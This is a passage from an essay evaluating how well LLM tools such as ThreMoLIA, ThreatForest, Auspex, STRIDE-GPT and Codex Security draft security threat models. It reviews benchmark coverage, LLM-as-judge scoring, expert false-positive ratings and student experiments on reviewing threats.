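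Ten of VulnBank's vulnerabilities are in its AI customer-support feature. The Microsoft tool missed all ten, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. Without those ten, ThreMoLIA's merged result covers 48 of the other 53 vulnerabilities and the Microsoft tool covers 35, so ThreMoLIA's lead shrinks from 23 to 13. The Microsoft tool covered every VulnBank flaw in session management and in the code that runs in users' browsers. On AzureGoat it missed cross-site scripting, even though it has a rule for that attack. The rule applies only to certain diagram elements, so the outcome may have depended on which symbols the researchers used.

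These are the most encouraging results for LLM-based tools, but there are several reasons for caution. The researchers were testing their own tool, ThreMoLIA. Their matching rule leaves room for judgment, and a broad threat about unchecked input might match several vulnerabilities. They did not penalize false positives, reasoning that a threat with no matching vulnerability can still be valid. GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognize their designs.

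The vulnerabilities in practice applications may also be unusually easy for LLMs to find. Developers tend to plant well-known flaws in these applications to teach students about them, and LLMs' training data covers the same flaws extensively. The answer key is less likely to include a mistake that depends on one company's business rules.

### LLMs as judges

Few companies have a reference list of the threats to their own systems, so an LLM that could grade a threat model without one would be useful. *ThreatForest*, an Amazon paper from July 2026, tried this. Its tool reads source code and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to generate threats, attack trees and mitigations. Three LLM raters scored every result from seven sample applications on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth LLM then checked the scores and could lower them but not raise them.

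The generated threats scored 0.63 on average, between "acceptable" (0.5) and "good" (0.75). The most common defect was a reference to components missing from the tool's summary of the application. A judge can check for this kind of error by comparing the threats with the summary.

To compare designs, the researchers also gave the same model the whole job in a single request, and the panel scored its threats at 0.71, higher than the full tool's. The single request cost about $1.33 per application, compared with $7.78 for the full tool, but it produced 87 attack steps on average instead of 240. An average quality score doesn't show which output is more complete, because a short list of good threats can score higher than a longer list that includes the same threats and some weaker ones.

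Missing threats are the main difficulty. The judges worked from the same summary of the application that the tool had used. If the summary left out a billing database, they would have had little reason to notice that the list of threats left it out too. The tool also produced exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications, which ranged from a chatbot to a car-manufacturing system, and it seems unlikely that they all had the same number worth listing.

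The researchers compared the panel's ratings with those of a judge from a different LLM family. The two were within one level on 97.6% of the five-level ratings but matched exactly only about half the time. This agreement makes the scores more reliable as measurements of what the threat models contain. It is weak evidence about omissions, since both judges could overlook the same threat. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots and plan for human experts to review the ratings, but the published scores do not reflect that review.

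### Why the results differ

A single draft threat model could plausibly do badly against an expert's list, yet cover most of the planted vulnerabilities and get nearly full marks for STRIDE labels. Common flaws such as unchecked input appear both in practice applications and in much of the training data, while experts may add threats that depend on how a particular system works. Assigning labels requires little detailed knowledge of either the common flaws or the system. The matching methods also differ, and a similarity score is more likely than a person to miss a match when the same flaw is described in different words.

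The tests also used different systems and LLMs, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each cause. A clean comparison would score the same drafts against all three kinds of answer key. Until someone does that, I would rely most on the poor results on expert-level threats when deciding whether a team can skip expert review, and on the vulnerability results when deciding whether a draft is worth generating.

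All of these figures are also somewhat out of date. The newest models with a known version in these tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. Current models may well do better, because the choice of LLM mattered in the human-baseline study. There is little evidence on later models. *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the newest models impressive but describes a sample answer, which opens with assets at risk and likely attackers, as "a bad threat model". The post gives an expert's opinion of one answer and no coverage score.

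Testing newer models need not be expensive. Munshi and colleagues spent about $500 on their entire experiment, and they published their dataset for others to use. Because the dataset is public, however, a model trained since 2025 may have had the answers in its training data.

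## What engineers must check and correct

Before engineers act on a draft, they have to correct its description of the system, discard threats that do not apply, add missing ones, and decide what to fix and how. Researchers have mostly studied how people discard threats, and know much less about how well people notice missing ones.

### The system description

Checking the description first makes sense because one wrong statement in it can produce several wrong threats. In *Applicability and Validity of AI-Driven Threat Modelling Tools*, Bakka (2025) found that some tools listed assets that the real system did not contain. If a draft description of the account-change API mentioned a store of card numbers that doesn't exist, the tool might list theft, tampering and weak encryption of those numbers as threats. Deleting the store from the description and running the tool again would remove all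 three.

Omissions are harder to spot, so a short checklist helps. OpenAI advises users of Codex Security to cover entry points, untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, authentication assumptions, and sensitive data or privileged actions. For the account-change API, an engineer could check that the description includes file uploads, how the billing service identifies its callers, and everything that reads the billing database.

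### Threats that do not apply

The most direct evidence on false positives comes from Auspex, JPMorgan Chase's tool. Crossman and colleagues had eight of the bank's experts review its draft threat models for eight real banking systems. Each expert had already modeled the system by hand, while Auspex, running on GPT-4-Turbo, had only the architecture diagram. The experts rated how far they agreed that each threat was realistic and said whether it was a false positive, which the survey defined as a threat that is not real or not possible.

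| Is the threat realistic? | False positive | Not a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 66 | 7 |
| Neutral | 3 | 28 |
| Agree or strongly agree | 16 | 126 |
| Total | 85 | 161 |

The experts marked 85 of the 246 threats (35%) as false positives. They considered only 126 (51%) both realistic and applicable. The average draft had 31 threats, so a reviewer would discard about 11 of them, keep 16 with some confidence and have to think harder about the other four.

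Experts called 16 threats both realistic and false positives, possibly because the attacks are realistic for banks in general but a control already blocks them in this system. If so, the reviewers needed to know about defenses that the diagram didn't show.

Despite the false positives, the experts mostly agreed that Auspex improved the threat modeling experience when combined with human expertise. That is plausible, since crossing out 11 bad threats may be quicker than thinking of 20 good ones, but Crossman and colleagues did not time either task. The experts were also volunteers from the bank that built the tool, so they may have liked it more than most engineers would. The main outlier among the ratings came from a system slightly outside what Auspex was designed for, a platform rather than a single application.

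The experts could also correct the category labels. Crossman and colleagues measured the corrections with Hamming loss:

Hamming loss = label decisions changed / (number of threats × number of categories)

The STRIDE labels had a loss of 0.23 on one of the eight systems and zero on the other seven. A loss of 0.23 would be about 41 changes on a list of 30 threats, which has 30 × 6 = 180 STRIDE decisions. The labels for confidentiality, integrity and availability had a loss of 0.03 on the same system and zero on the rest.

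Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts saw little need for changes. The labels may have been accurate, but light checking would produce the same numbers. Correcting labels is tedious, and an expert who has just marked a threat as a false positive has little reason to fix its category. The only expert who changed any labels changed many, which also seems to point to light checking by the others. The near-zero losses are therefore weak evidence that Auspex labels threats well.

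### Descriptions that help an engineer

A threat can apply to the system but be described in a way that doesn't help an engineer. Verreydt and colleagues want a description to be actionable (it pinpoints the flaw and proposes mitigations), motivated (it covers the threat's likelihood and impact) and specific to the system. For a face-recognition login, "the user can be spoofed" meets none of these criteria. A description in which an attacker holds up a good photograph or video of the user is at least specific to the system.

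The examples from ChatGPT and STRIDE-GPT concern the same kind of login, and most involve the feature vectors that the software computes from a face.

| Tool | More useful | Less useful |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Malware or an attacker extracts the stored feature vectors, so encrypt them using a protected area of the hardware | Attackers keep trying different feature vectors, so limit attempts and lock accounts |
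| STRIDE-GPT | An attacker reverse-engineers an exposed feature vector to identify the user, or trains a model on such vectors to fool the login | Log every successful and failed sign-in |

ChatGPT's better example covers what to protect and how, but not why anyone would want the numbers. STRIDE-GPT's better example includes that reason, so an engineer could combine the two into one threat that meets all three criteria.

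The weaker examples call for different corrections. Logging is a mitigation, so the engineer should move it out of the threat list and ask which threat it addresses. Limiting sign-in attempts is sound advice for almost any login, and the engineer may only need to confirm that the system already does it. Both tools produced good and bad descriptions, so a reviewer can't assume a whole list is good from its first few entries. Verreydt and colleagues left open what users themselves find useful, so the criteria are a sensible proposal that still needs testing.

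### Threats the draft missed

The Auspex study did not measure missed threats. Crossman and colleagues decided against using the experts' own threat models as an answer key because the experts had not followed a standard method. They could still have asked each expert which threats from the expert's own model were missing from the draft. Without that information, a draft that included 20 of 21 important threats could get the same ratings as one that included 20 of 60.

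Adam Shostack worries that less skilled readers won't notice such gaps in a draft. In his 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he examined Claude's answer to a prompt from the news site Tom's Hardware that asked for a security audit of some code. The answer identified serious flaws, including passwords stored as plain text and a way to inject commands into the database. But its list of "assets at risk" mixed things an attacker would want with attack methods and their consequences. Shostack called the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine."

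One entry in that list was the integrity of the application and its host, which an attacker could compromise through unsafe deserialization (letting a program rebuild objects from untrusted data). Shostack replied that unsafe deserialization was almost certainly not the only danger to the system's integrity. A beginner might see integrity on the list, assume the answer had covered it and stop looking. An engineer who worked through the system's components would have a better chance of finding the others.

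Shostack's example is a single answer to a short prompt, and tools such as STRIDE-GPT impose more structure. He also sells training, and the post advertises a course that spends a day on using LLMs for threat modeling. But he is on the advisory board of IriusRisk, a threat modeling company with its own AI assistants, so his business interests don't all favor the same conclusion. In Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he accepted that an LLM might improve security compared with no threat modeling or with untrained people doing it. He worried there that LLMs write confidently and at tedious length, so readers get bored and make poor judgments about the output.

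Adams, who created STRIDE-GPT, points out that people are inconsistent too, and sometimes miss a threat on a bad day. He told SE Radio that teams had used the tool to find valid threats missing from their earlier threat models, even with a fairly simple description of the application. This is a good reason to use a draft as a second opinion. This probably works best if the team lists its own threats first, since people who start from someone else's list may not look far beyond it.

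If the model writes the first draft, the team may also discuss the system less. Another Shostack + Friends post argues that much of the work in threat modeling goes into records, while much of the value comes from people taking part. An engineer who hears a colleague explain why the billing service trusts internal callers may remember it when designing the next service, and she is less likely to learn it from a generated table.

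### Priorities and mitigations

Adams estimates from experience that an adequate threat model of a typical enterprise system takes 20 to 25 hours by hand, and that STRIDE-GPT can cut this by at least 75%, to five or six hours at most. He allows about half a day of that for carefully checking the threats and their risk ratings, so checking would take up most of the remaining time. A team that skipped the checking would appear to save even more.

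To check a mitigation, engineers ask whether the system already has it, whether it would stop the attack and whether the risk justifies implementing it. The team has to answer the last question itself or tell the model how much risk the organization accepts. Adams suggests creating a ticket in the team's work tracker for each threat the team chooses to mitigate, and another for the mitigation. The team can then use the generated test cases to confirm that the mitigation works and still works after later changes.

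An LLM may not help inexperienced people much with setting priorities. Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements*, asked 23 postgraduate students to propose 15 security requirements for a web application they were developing. The students chose two as must-haves, two as should-haves and two as could-haves, then rated those six on eight criteria, such as cost and the risk of leaving the feature out. Twelve students could use an LLM and 11 could not. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any item.

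With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and students with access to the LLM didn't have to use it. No one assessed whether the chosen requirements were good. Fujs and colleagues did find differences by professional experience. For instance, students with no experience gave the first should-have feature a median cost of 2 out of 5, while those with at least two years gave it a 3. But only 5 of the 48 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

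### How well people judge threats with an LLM's help

Mbaka and Tuma (2024) tested the discarding step more directly in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. The paper is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before running an experiment, and includes a pilot with 41 master's students, about half of them new to secure design. After four and a half hours of training, the students reviewed threats to two common tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. Each task had five real threats and five bogus ones.

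One bogus threat was that an attacker who had not signed in could submit code to the repository. The answer key's reason for ruling it out is that GitHub lets owners set rules that protect parts of a repository. In practice, a reviewer would have to check that the owner had turned those rules on.

Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned the students to four groups, which had a data flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, both, or neither. The last column below sums the real threats that students accepted and the bogus threats they rejected.

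| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| LLM | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and LLM | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with an LLM accepted more real threats but also more bogus ones. The LLM alone made almost no difference to the number of correct decisions. Students with both aids barely beat the 10 correct decisions they would expect from guessing. Each group had only about 10 members, so the exact ranking may be due to chance. All 21 students with LLM access took the first advice it gave. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very old, and a current model would probably give better advice. But a reviewer who accepts the first answer will still accept any mistakes in it.

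Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), a set of slides for a July 2025 workshop, summarizes what appears to be the completed study. Having some extra material was no better than having none, having both diagrams and LLMs was no better than having one of them, and the two were equivalent. The slides contain no figures and don't specify who took part, though Mbaka notes that most of her research used students.

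A related experiment suggests some caution in relying on people's own reports that an aid helped them. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries judged real and fabricated threats without an LLM. Students perceived data flow diagrams as more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system. Yet the data flow diagrams did not significantly improve their judgments. Likewise, the Auspex experts' favorable opinion of the tool, even if sincere, may not show that their threat models improved.

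Whether someone can safely use a draft may depend on how much they know about the system. The reviewers in the Auspex study were experts who knew the systems, and they used that knowledge to identify the 85 false positives. The students in the pilot had much less information and accepted many bogus threats. Crossman and colleagues nevertheless argue that Auspex gives people unfamiliar with threat modeling a reliable starting point and might even teach them. No controlled study seems to have tested practicing engineers on the full job of correcting an LLM-drafted threat model, which includes finding the threats it missed.

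### A working review loop: Codex Security

Most of the tools described so far produce a threat model for the team to use. Codex Security also uses the threat model to direct an automated search for vulnerabilities, so engineers can see the effect of a correction. OpenAI started the product in 2025 as a private beta called Aardvark and released it under its present name in March 2026. It was still a research preview in October.

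The tool reads a code repository and drafts a threat model. OpenAI uses the term for a short security summary of the software: where attackers could enter, what the system trusts, which data is sensitive and which code matters most. An engineer edits this summary, and the tool uses it to decide where to look and how serious each finding is. The tool then tries to reproduce suspected vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and proposes patches for people to review. If the engineer changes a finding's severity, the tool can use that change to refine the threat model for later scans.

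Suppose the first scan for the account-change API reports minor problems in a test folder and nothing about the billing service. OpenAI's documentation recommends editing the threat model when findings miss the areas a team cares about or turn up in unexpected places. The engineer could add a rule that only the public API should be able to send billing changes, and ask for a review of that boundary. The next scan could then check the code against that rule.

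The same loop could also spread a mistake. If an engineer wrongly marks a billing flaw as minor, the tool may give similar flaws less weight. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page recommends starting with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers, which should make such mistakes easier to catch. Reviewers also need to check what the threat model leaves out. If a scan finds nothing in a neglected area, the tool may not have searched it thoroughly.

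OpenAI's published figures measure the vulnerabilities that the tool finds, not the quality of its threat models. *Introducing Aardvark* reports that the tool detected 92% of known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in test repositories. During the beta, OpenAI cut false positives by more than half and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%, but did not publish the starting rates. Better threat models may have contributed to these improvements, but so may better LLMs or the step that reproduces each vulnerability. To measure the threat model's effect, OpenAI could scan the same repositories with the original draft, an edited version and no threat model.
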